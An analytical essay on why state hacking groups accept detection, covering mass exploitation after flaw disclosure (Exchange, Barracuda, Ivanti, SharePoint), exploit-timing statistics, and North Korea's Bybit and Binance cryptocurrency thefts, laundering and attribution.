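Hafnium may have hurried because it expected the flaw to be fixed soon. Under the Axelrod-Iliev model, hurrying makes sense when a tool is about to expire, and the dates fit this explanation. American prosecutors also allege that on 28 February a contract hacker, Xu Zewei, updated a Chinese state security officer on his successful intrusions, and that the officer told him to get a list of other successful ones from a colleague. If so, Chinese intelligence was reviewing which intrusions had succeeded just as the rush began, but the allegation doesn't include an order to speed up. Hafnium would also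 have needed a reason to expect a fix. It could have noticed victims blocking its access, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

A leak would supply the missing reason, although the exploit and the patch date could have leaked separately. The evidence for a leaked exploit is fairly good. Tsai writes that the demonstration code DEVCORE had sent to Microsoft turned up in real attacks in late February. He says a thorough investigation ruled out a leak from DEVCORE, but that is the company's own account. Newspapers reported on 12 March that Microsoft was investigating how the code got out. Unit 42 found that one of the passwords, from 28 February, was "orange", and Tsai is known as Orange Tsai. He had tweeted in January about a very serious flaw, but joked after the patch that nobody had guessed it was in Exchange. If the password refers to him, whoever chose it knew something that wasn't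 public, but the choice of word could also be a coincidence.

The evidence that the patch date leaked is only circumstantial. Winterford says it looked as though someone knew an unscheduled patch was imminent. But Microsoft's message to DEVCORE on 27 February can't have set off scanning that began on the 26th, and an attacker who knew only the original patch date of 9 March would have had enough reason to start scanning.

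Independent discovery explains the January attacks much better than the February ones. Tsai points out that the January attackers used the same first flaw as DEVCORE but combined it with different ones, which convinced him that two teams had found it separately. He also thinks the flaw was simple enough for any careful reviewer to spot. That would make it an exception to the low rediscovery rates that Axelrod and Iliev cite for browsers. Winterford raises the possibility that someone stole the research from DEVCORE, since Chinese hackers routinely target Taiwan. The start date of the attacks would help settle this, because DEVCORE found the flaw on 10 December. The attackers could have stolen it if they began using it on 3 January, but not if they were already using it in November.

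However, five more groups are unlikely to have each discovered the flaw on their own and started using it within three days of one another. They more likely got it from a common source, such as a leak, a supplier or another hacking group. Some of them had shared tools before. Only the Winnti Group used the ShadowPad backdoor until the end of 2019, but at least five other groups, including Tick, had since obtained it. ESET could not say how the exploit spread.

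The last possibility is that someone shared the exploit so that a crowd of attackers would hide the original spies. The crowd did have that effect, and DomainTools expected it to make attribution "difficult if not impossible", but nobody has produced evidence that anyone planned it. It would also have been a risky form of cover, because the crowd brought emergency patches, a White House warning and rival hackers on the same servers, which all threatened whatever access the original group still had.

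A mixture of these explanations fits best. At least one group had probably found the flaw independently by early January, and others got a working exploit from a shared source in late February. Some of them seem to have known or guessed that a patch was coming soon. Criminals and others joined after Microsoft released the patch.

### The clean-up

Administrators patched quickly by the usual standards. Microsoft counted 100,000 unpatched servers on 9 March and 82,000 on 12 March. It released a one-click tool for organisations that couldn't install the full update, and by 25 March more than 92% of the known servers had either the patch or a temporary protection.

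Removing the intruders took longer. Many of the unpatched servers that Microsoft examined held several web shells, and some attackers removed their competitors. The operators of Lemon Duck, a cryptocurrency-mining network, broke into one server that already had someone else's web shell, deleted the rival's files and then closed the flaw. An administrator who checked that server would have found it protected against the flaw, though a hacker still controlled it. As the number of unpatched machines fell, attackers also began adding administrator accounts and turning on ordinary remote-access features, which a search for web shells would miss.

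Many attackers had also stolen passwords. The gang behind the DoejoCrypt ransomware ran its password-collecting script on many more systems than it held to ransom. Stolen passwords keep working after the patch unless the victim changes them, and Microsoft warned that attackers could use them to get back in by another route.

At the end of March, hundreds of web shells were still running on American servers whose owners seemed unable to remove them. The FBI got a court's permission to delete them, and on 13 April the Justice Department announced that the FBI had done so. Agents had copied the web shells and then sent each one a command that made the server delete it. The operation covered only the remaining web shells of one early group. It didn't patch the servers or look for anything else the hackers had installed, and the FBI was still trying to notify the owners at the time of the announcement.

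How much access the attackers kept is unknown. In the United States, owners had removed web shells from thousands of machines before the FBI stepped in, so most of that access apparently lasted only weeks. No comparable count exists for stolen passwords or hidden accounts.

### Did the attackers accept detection?

The groups that arrived after 2 March almost certainly accepted that they would be detected, since every competent defender was looking for them by then. But they had little to lose, because the flaw they used was already public.

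If the groups that started a few days earlier knew a fix was coming, they gave up at most a week or so of secret use in exchange for thousands of footholds. If they didn't know, they exposed one of the most valuable zero-days of the decade when they could have kept using it quietly, which would suggest either real indifference to detection or poor judgement.

Each Hafnium web shell the FBI removed had its own file path and name, which may have made the shells harder for server owners to find. Perhaps Hafnium accepted that the world would notice the campaign but still hoped that individual victims would miss the web shell on their own server. But varying a file name takes almost no effort, so this is weak evidence of how much Hafnium cared about hiding them.

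There is even less evidence about the Chinese government. The United States and its partners blamed the Ministry of State Security in July 2021, and prosecutors say its officers supervised some of the intrusions. But no public evidence shows that any official weighed the risk of exposure and approved a mass hack.

The noisy phase also differed from a smash-and-grab because the attackers were racing to plant footholds for later use, which defenders could remove if they detected them. Clean-up could not undo the email thefts that Volexity noticed in January, but those were over before the rush began.

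## Why do states exploit more once a flaw is disclosed?

The rush to attack Exchange servers began days before Microsoft released a fix. More often the rush comes just after disclosure, when the vendor or a security company tells the public about the flaw. Attackers have reason to act then, even though defenders are most alert, because the flaw will soon be of little use to them.

Disclosure limits how long the tool will keep working, so under the Axelrod-Iliev model the group that holds it should use it even for small gains. Other hackers can also use the patch to find the flaw and attack machines that haven't been patched. Their attacks give the original group some cover, as happened in the Exchange case.

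Once a flaw is disclosed, a state hacking group loses almost no secrecy by attacking one more victim. It can plant backdoors widely and choose among them later, as some of the Exchange hackers may have done.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used data from 11 million computers and found that attacks on a flaw grew by up to 100,000 times once it was public. But the study counted attackers of every kind, many of whom only learn of a flaw when it is disclosed. To test the argument about states, we need cases in which investigators followed one group before and after disclosure.

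### Barracuda, 2023

Barracuda Networks sells a device, the Email Security Gateway, that screens a customer's incoming mail. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues at Mandiant (2023) describe how a group they call UNC4841 began breaking into these devices in October 2022. They judge with high confidence that the group was spying for China. The group emailed attachments that took control of the device when it scanned them. The messages looked like badly written spam, probably to discourage analysts from looking closely, and nobody at Barracuda noticed the break-ins for seven months.

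Barracuda discovered the intrusions on 19 May 2023 and began sending out fixes within two days. The group altered its malware on 21 and 22 May, then rapidly targeted victims in at least 16 countries from 22 to 24 May. Barracuda did not announce the flaw until 23 May, so the group was probably reacting to losing its access rather than to the publicity.

Uren (2023), in *China's Barracuda Hacks Were Just Plain Rude*, had assumed that this burst was an attempt to gain more victims, but Mandiant told him that the group was trying to keep its access to devices it had already compromised. Later, SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* reported that Mandiant and Barracuda had found no newly compromised devices since the patch of 20 May. The Record reported that use of the flaw had surged much earlier, in November 2022.

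The group got into about 5% of the gateways. Mandiant's Charles Carmakal, quoted in Computer Weekly, put the number of victims at "hundreds of organisations". Almost a third of the identified victims were government agencies. After discovery, the group picked out the victims it cared about most. It put one new backdoor on about 5.8% of the compromised devices, mainly at governments and technology firms, and another on about 2.6%. The second backdoor appeared as early as 30 May, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Mandiant saw the campaign's most intense activity in the early June surge.

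UNC4841 therefore worked faster and changed its tools, but did not expand the campaign. It also kept trying to hide, and its revised main backdoor was harder to analyse than the original. It seems to have accepted that Barracuda knew about the campaign while hoping that individual customers would miss the new backdoors. Barracuda eventually told affected customers to replace their devices, whatever patches they had installed.

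### Ivanti, 2024

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that employees use to reach their employer's network from outside. A suspected Chinese group had been exploiting two zero-days in it since at least 3 December 2023. Mandiant calls the group UNC5221 and Volexity calls it UTA0178. When Ivanti disclosed the flaws on 10 January 2024, it said fewer than 10 customers had been attacked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ivanti Zero-Days Exploited By Multiple Actors Globally*. Ivanti published a workaround but had no patch until 31 January.

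Mass exploitation began the next day. By 14 January Volexity had scanned about 30,000 addresses and found more than 1,700 compromised gateways, as Help Net Security's *1,700 Ivanti VPN devices compromised. Are yours among them?* reported. Another scan brought the total to over 2,100, according to Anvilogic. The attackers apparently did not select their victims, which ranged from small businesses to some of the world's largest companies.

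Volexity believed the original group was responsible for these break-ins. The hacked gateways carried a variant of a web shell from the earlier intrusions. Christopher Glyer of Microsoft also blamed the "same actor", The Register reported. If they are right, a group that had attacked a handful of selected targets for over a month broke into more than a thousand others within four days of disclosure. Volexity's new scanning method explains some of the jump in the count, but several organisations reported break-ins dating from 11 January.

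Mandiant was more cautious. *Cutting Edge, Part 2* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) described broad and largely automated exploitation by UNC5221 and by groups Mandiant couldn't identify. Mandiant thought other groups had probably adopted some of the same tools, which would make a shared web shell weaker evidence of who was responsible. A month later, *Cutting Edge, Part 3* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) attributed mass attempts to "a small number of China-nexus threat actors". The Ivanti case is still the best evidence that a state group expands its exploitation after disclosure, but nobody can say exactly how much of the expansion came from that group.

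The group didn't withdraw for long, if at all. Mandiant found it using another Ivanti zero-day, which the vendor disclosed in January 2025. In a related case that spring, suspected Chinese hackers exploited a flaw that Ivanti had patched in February but thought was minor. Wolfram, Edie and colleagues thought the hackers had probably studied the patch to learn how to attack gateways that lacked it (*Suspected China-Nexus Threat Actor Actively Exploiting Critical Ivanti Connect Secure Vulnerability (CVE-2025-22457)*).

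### SharePoint and React, 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. On 8 July 2025 Microsoft patched two flaws in it, known together as ToolShell, but attackers found a way around the fix. The Dutch company Eye Security saw a wave of break-ins from 18 July, and Microsoft began releasing emergency patches on 20 July. Two days later Microsoft blamed three groups based in China: Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, which it called state groups, and Storm-2603, which also deployed ransomware.

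Eye Security soon counted more than 400 compromised systems. Mandiant found at least two groups that had used the flaws as zero-days and three more that joined after the late July patches, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Some intruders copied the servers' cryptographic keys, which would let them return after the patch unless the owner replaced the keys. Attackers changed their methods after the first fix and then hit many more victims, but no public count breaks down the victims by group, so we don't know how much the two state groups sped up.

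On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed and patched React2Shell, a flaw that let outsiders run code on servers. Amazon reported that groups it linked to China, including Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, tried to exploit the flaw within hours. Within days Unit 42 had confirmed more than 30 affected organisations, though states may not have been responsible for every case.

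Nobody has shown that these groups knew of the React flaw before disclosure. If they didn't, they had no secret tool to lose and were just quick to use a public one. Amazon noticed that some attackers were using demonstration code from the internet that didn't work. Failed attempts like these attract attention for no gain. The attackers might have been indifferent to detection, or they might have been running automated attacks with little supervision.

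### Ivanti again, 2026

On 29 January 2026 Ivanti disclosed two zero-days in a different product, Endpoint Manager Mobile, which organisations use to manage employees' phones. Attackers were already exploiting them. The threat researcher Ryan Dewhurst told CyberScoop that the attacks started as "tightly scoped zero-day exploitation", and mass exploitation followed soon after disclosure and the release of attack code. Telekom Security's *Mass exploitation of CVE-2026-1281 and CVE-2026-1340 in Ivanti EPMM* (2026) notes that Germany's cybersecurity agency also warned of widespread attacks.

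The sequence closely resembles the 2024 case. But Ivanti declined to say how many customers were affected, and neither account names a state. Without knowing who the early attackers were, we can't tell whether they sped up or newcomers did all the mass exploitation.

### How quickly do attackers use new flaws?

The most quoted figure is Mandiant's average time-to-exploit. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) explains that this is the time from the vendor's release of a patch to the first observed exploitation, so a negative number means the attacks came first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of −7 days.

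Other companies measure different things. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures how long a published flaw takes to reach CISA's list of known exploited flaws. SafeBreach (2026) cites the research company VulnCheck's figure for the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
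| Mandiant: mean time from patch to first observed exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | About −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7: median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5.0 days (2025) |
| Rapid7: mean time from publication to CISA's list | 61.0 days | 28.5 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: share of exploited flaws used on or before publication | Not given | 29% (2025) |

A few long-running secret campaigns can make Mandiant's average negative even when most exploitation starts at or after the patch, unless the calculation leaves out extreme cases. Attackers had used the Barracuda flaw for 222 days when the patch came out. If they had first used 30 other flaws on the day each was patched, the average for all 31 would be about −7 days. VulnCheck's 29% suggests a similar pattern, although it is measured from publication and may cover a different set of flaws.

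All these figures also cover only flaws that somebody exploited. Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, twice as many as the year before but only 0.8% of the total. The time measurements stop at the first attack, or when CISA lists the flaw, so they don't count the attacks that follow.

Defenders are still slow to fix flaws. SafeBreach cites one finding that 63% of critical flaws on the exploited list remained unfixed after a week, and another that organisations take an average of 54.8 days to fix serious flaws in devices and networks. A disclosed flaw may therefore stay useful for weeks against a careless victim, although the most careful may fix it in a day.

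It's hard to tell how much AI has changed this. The latest averages stop at 2025, so they don't capture the effect of AI-assisted exploit writing in 2026. Kutscher reports that attackers are using AI to work faster, but doesn't think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI. AI that helps attackers turn patches into exploits can't explain attacks that begin before the patch. It could still make the rush after disclosure worse, because the original group would have less time before other attackers started using the flaw.

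### Does China get flaws early?

A government that learns of a flaw before the public does can exploit it, and has some warning of when it will stop working. Since September 2021, Chinese rules whose stated purpose is to get flaws fixed have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules also restrict what researchers can publish before a fix, and bar them from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

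*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft's 2022 review of digital threats suggested that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese use of zero-days. Both findings show that the state can use the reports for hacking, but neither traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. The Chinese government says it opposes hacking.

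If Chinese intelligence uses these reports, many of the tools it gets from them will be short-lived, because the vendor already knows about the flaw and is presumably working on a patch. In the model's terms, these tools have low Persistence from the start, which favours using them quickly.

Attackers may also have learned of flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies, some of them Chinese, details of flaws before the patches come out so that they can prepare defences. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, said that members received notices about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. Microsoft dated the first attempts to exploit them to 7 July. Childs considered a leak from the programme the most likely explanation.

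The programme had leaked before. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. According to the Wall Street Journal, Microsoft had also sent Exchange attack code to partners on 23 February 2021, a few days before the mass scanning.

But the ToolShell evidence is about timing and precedent, and the flaws could have got out in other ways. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and another group might have found the flaws independently. The attackers who got round the July patch could have learned enough from the patch itself. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. In August Microsoft said it had stopped giving demonstration code to some Chinese companies, but it did not confirm that any of them had leaked it. China's foreign ministry said it didn't know the details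 and objected to what it called smears.

### Groups that stay quiet

When attackers rushed to exploit Ivanti gateways in January 2024, some used another flaw to get round the company's workaround. Lin and colleagues called this activity "highly targeted, limited" and distinct from the mass exploitation. These intruders erased their traces and returned the gateway to a clean state. By February, Mandiant was attributing this method to a separate group, UNC5325. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) also warned that attackers had got past the first workaround.

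The second flaw was still a zero-day at the time, so these attackers had a reason to be careful with it. Their restraint fits the timing model, but it also means that a noisy rush to exploit a product doesn't stop other hackers from quietly spying on its users.

Spies in general still prefer to stay inside a network for a long time. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had typically spent 14 days inside a network before anyone found them, but 122 days in espionage cases. Some spies used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM to stay for nearly 400 days. Kutscher contrasts these groups with criminals, who wanted immediate results.

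States may also stop using a flaw after disclosure more often than the famous cases suggest. A group that abandons a flaw as soon as it becomes public doesn't contribute to the surge in exploitation, and investigators may never learn that the group had used it.

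## Why does North Korea steal money it will be blamed for?

A spy who copies documents may go unnoticed for years, but a cryptocurrency exchange soon notices when its funds are gone. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large exchange where people buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea five days later. In October 2026 more than $6 billion disappeared from Binance, the world's largest exchange, and the FBI blamed the same group.

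North Korea denies such accusations. If the Americans are right, these thefts are the clearest examples of a state accepting detection, because nobody could plan one without expecting the victim to notice. It is harder to establish whether North Korea's leaders also accept being blamed.

### The Bybit theft

Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, traces the break-in to a developer's laptop at an outside platform that Bybit used. Malicious code then sent a transfer to the hackers' addresses. Bybit's employees realised something was wrong only after the money had moved, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. The hackers therefore stayed hidden until the theft, which was then certain to be noticed.

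On 26 February, the FBI (2025) called the operation TraderTraitor and warned that the thieves had already spread some of the money across thousands of addresses. The Wilson Center says TraderTraitor is part of the Third Bureau of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service.

Most of the stolen money was ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The thieves laundered 499,000 ether in ten days but took months to turn it into ordinary money, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic in Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about two thirds of the money but had lost track of more than a quarter. Being able to trace the money did not mean they could recover it, and only about 3% was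 ever frozen.

### Why the victim always notices

A blockchain is a public list of a cryptocurrency's transfers that many computers copy and check. Anyone can watch coins leave an exchange's known addresses. The list doesn't give the owners' names, but tracing companies can often connect new addresses to earlier thefts. The exchange also can't keep quiet about a theft for long, because its customers want their money. Binance, for example, suspended withdrawals as soon as it noticed the theft.

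Some victims have been slower to notice a theft. In March 2022 hackers took about $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. The record of the theft was public, but Ronin's operators found out only six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw funds.

North Korea's best-known bank robbery needed more concealment than a cryptocurrency theft does. In February 2016 hackers used Bangladesh Bank's connection to SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, to order almost $1 billion out of the central bank's account in New York. They also tampered with the bank's systems so that staff wouldn't see the confirmations, because banks can stop a suspicious transfer and sometimes reverse it. Other banks blocked most of the orders, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it vanished through casinos. No bank can reverse a bitcoin transfer, so a cryptocurrency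 thief has less reason to hide the theft once it has begun.

The FBI now attributes these thefts much faster. It took about seven months to blame North Korea for the June 2022 theft of $100 million from Harmony, another cryptocurrency service, according to The Standard's *North Korean hacker groups stole US100m in crypto heist last year*. It took two days to attribute the Binance theft. Two other tracing companies, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, named TraderTraitor within a day of that theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). By the time of the Binance theft, North Korea had good reason to expect a quick accusation.

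### The race between laundering and freezing

Since the thieves can't hide the theft, they try to move the money faster than others can freeze it. They first exchange any coins that an issuer can freeze. Then they split up the rest, move it between blockchains and mix it with other people's money to make it harder to trace. Finally they sell it for ordinary currency, often through brokers who trade outside the exchanges.

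Stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar, are the easiest cryptocurrencies to freeze, because the companies that issue them can block any address. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do this. This seems to explain most of the difference between the two biggest thefts.

| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 February 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| Amount | About $1.5 billion | $6.3–6.4 billion |
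| Main assets | Ether and related tokens | 54% stablecoins, the rest mostly ether and bitcoin |
| Time until the FBI named North Korea | 5 days | 2 days |
| Share frozen | About 3% | About 44% |

The Binance theft also provides the best measurements of the race. It lasted nearly four hours, according to Elliptic's figures in 品傳媒's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), but the thieves took most of the money in about the first 20 minutes. Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze about $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main theft. Its competitor Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

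The thieves had exchanged about $786 million of the $3.46 billion in stablecoins they stole, less than a quarter, by the time the freezes took effect. But they did not need to act quickly to keep the ether and bitcoin.

The thieves then made thousands of small transfers but left most of the ether and bitcoin alone. In less than four days they used about 12,000 addresses, or a new one roughly every 25 seconds. Elliptic thought ordinary software was doing this, not an AI agent, because it made transfers at fixed intervals and blindly repeated failed ones. The transfers also paused in a pattern that looked like human working hours. Nine addresses held 89% of the ether, and that ether did not move for more than two weeks.

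On 17 November the thieves began moving the large reserves. By late November they had moved about 488,000 ether, worth $830 million, and exchanged about a quarter of it for bitcoin, according to Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas para lavar parte de los* (2026). They might have been waiting for attention to fade, or the launderers might have been busy. A similar delay followed the theft of $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget on 24 September. CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026) reports that the Bitget thieves began laundering bitcoin on 6 November and laundered $161 million of it in 11 days.

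More than $600 million of the Binance money passed through THORChain, an online exchange that doesn't check its customers' identities, though some of that may be double-counted. The FBI had asked the people who run THORChain's computers to block the thieves' addresses. Howcroft reports in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* that one of the exchange's founders replied to a post about the laundering with "It's not laundering if you can track where it went!!!" But tracking the money helps mainly if someone along the route is willing to stop it.

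This could happen next at the brokers who turn cryptocurrency into cash. In late November Elliptic estimated that the great majority of the Binance loot had not yet been cashed out. Freezing the coins doesn't automatically return them to the victim. American agencies had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, and prosecutors went to court for over $1.1 billion of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

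### How much has North Korea stolen?

There is no official total for the cryptocurrency North Korea has stolen. Companies that trace cryptocurrency decide which thefts to attribute to North Korea, and they usually value the coins at their price when stolen. Their figures for different periods do not form a consistent series.

| Period | Amount | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Six years to 2023 | More than $3 billion | Recorded Future |
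| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to early December 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs |
| January to 30 October 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) gives the figures for 2024 and earlier, and for the first half of 2026. Choi's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025) gives the 2025 figure.

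TRM counts only hacks and exploits. It leaves out scams, phishing and the wages of North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under false names, so its totals understate what the country earns online. TRM and Chainalysis also disagree about the years before 2026. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts $12.8 billion since 2017, including $5.4 billion from before 2026. Chainalysis's total up to the end of 2025 was $6.75 billion. The difference of more than $1.3 billion is nearly as large as the Bybit theft, and probably arises because the companies blame North Korea for different thefts and start counting from different dates.

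A few operations dominate any count. Five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin) make up $9.1 billion of TRM's total, and Binance alone is about half. Before the Binance theft, 2026 looked quiet. The largest thefts in the first half were $292 million from KelpDAO and $285 million from Drift, both blockchain-based financial services. Adding Bitget and Binance to TRM's first-half figure gives almost exactly its total of $7.4 billion for the year to 30 October.

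The annual totals are therefore a poor measure of how hard North Korea is trying. Its hackers may attempt about the same number of large thefts each year and succeed at one or two. Chainalysis linked North Korea to 74% fewer known attacks in 2025, even as the amount stolen rose by 51%. The company suspected it was seeing only the most visible part of the activity, according to PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026).

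### What the money pays for

American officials say the thefts support North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. In March 2024, a panel of experts working for the UN Security Council reported one government's estimate that illicit cyber operations paid for about 40% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The panel didn't name the government, and outsiders can't check the estimate.

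Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate that month. The United States and ten other countries later set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work, though without the UN's authority. Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that the team, like the FBI, describes TraderTraitor as a state unit tasked with stealing cryptocurrency.

The evidence linking any particular theft to any particular weapon is weak, because nobody can follow the money once a broker has paid it out in cash. Even if the cash was spent on food or luxury goods, it would free other money for weapons.

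The thefts are large for such a poor country. The Binance haul was worth about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output, according to Howcroft. PC Gamer cites a UN estimate that such activity brings in 13% of GDP, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. If the $6.3 billion haul is a sixth of the economy, 13% is nearly $5 billion a year, more than twice what Chainalysis counted for 2025. The UN figure may include other kinds of online fraud, or assume a much smaller economy.

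### Why the bargain pays

North Korea can profit even if it loses most of what it steals. About $3.6 billion of the Binance money was not frozen. If the launderers cashed out only a tenth of that, North Korea would get about $360 million, more than the whole DMM Bitcoin theft was worth. Ari Redbord of TRM made the same point in an interview with Howcroft, and expected the laundering to take months or even years.

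**Sanctions** deter North Korea less than they would a country with more to lose. Its trade and banking are already severely restricted, so new sanctions can take away only what remains. In the extended Axelrod-Iliev rule, C (the expected punishment) is therefore probably small for each additional theft, even if sanctions as a whole do the country great harm. Sanctions also make stolen money more attractive, because North Korea has few legal ways to earn foreign currency.

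That doesn't make C zero. After the DMM Bitcoin theft, South Korea added sanctions on 15 North Koreans, but governments could do more to punish the foreign brokers and services that launder the money. North Korea might also want existing sanctions lifted, and a new theft could make that harder. The argument applies best to a threat to add more names to a sanctions list.

The hackers can also quite cheaply replace whatever they can no longer use once they are detected. In March 2024 a TraderTraitor hacker approached someone with access to DMM Bitcoin's money, using a malicious file disguised as a test for job applicants, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024). The FBI made this public in December 2024, but in September 2026 attackers posing as recruiters still fooled somebody connected to Binance. An invented recruiter costs far less than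 a zero-day, and the trick evidently still works on some people despite the warnings.

A foothold inside a large exchange is much harder to replace, and the theft exposes it. Under the timing model, attackers therefore do better to wait until a very large sum is within reach. The Binance theft came more than four months after an engineer installed a tampered programming tool in June. That delay fits the model, but the attackers may have needed the time to reach the systems that approve transfers, and might have stolen the money sooner if they could.

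The hackers themselves are also hard to punish. American prosecutors can charge a hacker in Pyongyang, but they can't arrest him unless he travels. This may be why the response to the Binance theft concentrated on the money. A freeze takes away part of the gain within minutes, while sanctions and indictments come later and may not affect the thieves. Freezing works only because issuers can disable a coin after the theft, which nobody can do to a copied file.

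### Is Pyongyang indifferent to being blamed?

The hackers try not to be noticed too early. According to Binance's account in The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), they spent months inside or around the exchange, using a tampered tool and a fake job interview. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) describes other campaigns in which North Korean hackers invented companies and their staff.

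North Korea's hackers use false identities and launder the money they steal, but neither practice shows that they mind being blamed afterwards. An engineer who knew that a recruiter worked for North Korean intelligence wouldn't open the recruiter's file, so the hackers need a false identity whether or not the government minds being blamed. They launder the money to make it usable, and would have to do so even if North Korea openly admitted the theft.

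Conduct after the thefts is more informative. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft, and 20 months later the same group apparently robbed Binance. Elliptic saw the same basic laundering pattern after both thefts: the thieves exchanged what they stole for bitcoin, then mixed it. A state worried about blame might have tried harder to disguise itself. The repetition doesn't prove that the thieves didn't care about blame, though, because they may have had few other ways to launder so much money.

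North Korea keeps denying everything, which is the best evidence that it is not completely indifferent to blame. In March 2026 its foreign ministry called such accusations "absurd slander". iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026) reports that after the Binance theft Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, rejected the FBI's claim as a political provocation. A denial has almost no downside and may occasionally help. Shortly after the FBI's announcement, President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea" and that if it was, "we'll talk to North Korea about it", according to Mediafax's *FBI acuză hackerii nord-coreeni de furtul a 6,3 miliarde de dolari* (2026). His doubts may have had more to do with his hopes for diplomacy than with North Korea's denials.

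North Korea seems to want to avoid blame, but not enough to give up much for it. This is inferred from two decades of accusations and several years of very large thefts. No public evidence shows what Kim Jong Un or his intelligence chiefs expected before any of the thefts. The hackers' superiors may also judge them mainly by how much money they bring in, with nobody asking them to consider the diplomatic consequences.

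## What have states paid after being publicly blamed?

North Korea has so little legal trade left that its thefts reveal little about how a richer state would react to being blamed. China and Russia have more to lose. Western governments have publicly blamed both many times but have usually penalized only a few officers, contractors or companies.

### A ledger of consequences

In 2014 hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published its emails shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. A year later the US government's personnel office announced that hackers had stolen the records of more than 20 million people. Two more recent cases are Chinese. Salt Typhoon is a spying campaign against telephone companies, and Volt Typhoon is a group that American officials accuse of preparing to sabotage infrastructure.

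The delay in the table runs from the day the intrusion became public to the first formal accusation by a government.

| Operation | State blamed | Delay | Response | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea | Under 4 weeks | US sanctions in January 2015; charges against one man in 2018 | Bank and cryptocurrency thefts |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Russia | 10 years | French statement in April 2025 | APT28 kept hacking long before the statement |
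| US personnel office, 2015 | China, informally | No formal accusation at the time | No charges | An agreement that didn't cover this kind of spying |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Nearly 8 months | US and EU sanctions; charges against six officers in 2020 | Sandworm kept attacking Ukraine |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | 4 months, after a tentative statement in January 2021 | Ten expulsions, sanctions on technology firms, limits on buying Russian government debt | The same service kept attacking technology suppliers |
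| Exchange, 2021 | China | 4½ months | Joint statement with allies; FBI removal of web shells; one arrest in 2025 | Chinese groups joined later mass hacks |
| Volt Typhoon, 2023 onwards | China | None | FBI clean-up of hijacked routers | A new network of hacked machines |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 onwards | China | About a month | Sanctions on one contractor in January 2025; a wider plan shelved | Suspected break-in at congressional email accounts |
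| Bybit, 2025 | North Korea | 5 days | About 3% of the money frozen | More cryptocurrency thefts |

The last column gives only what happened next. Without the penalty, the state might have done more.

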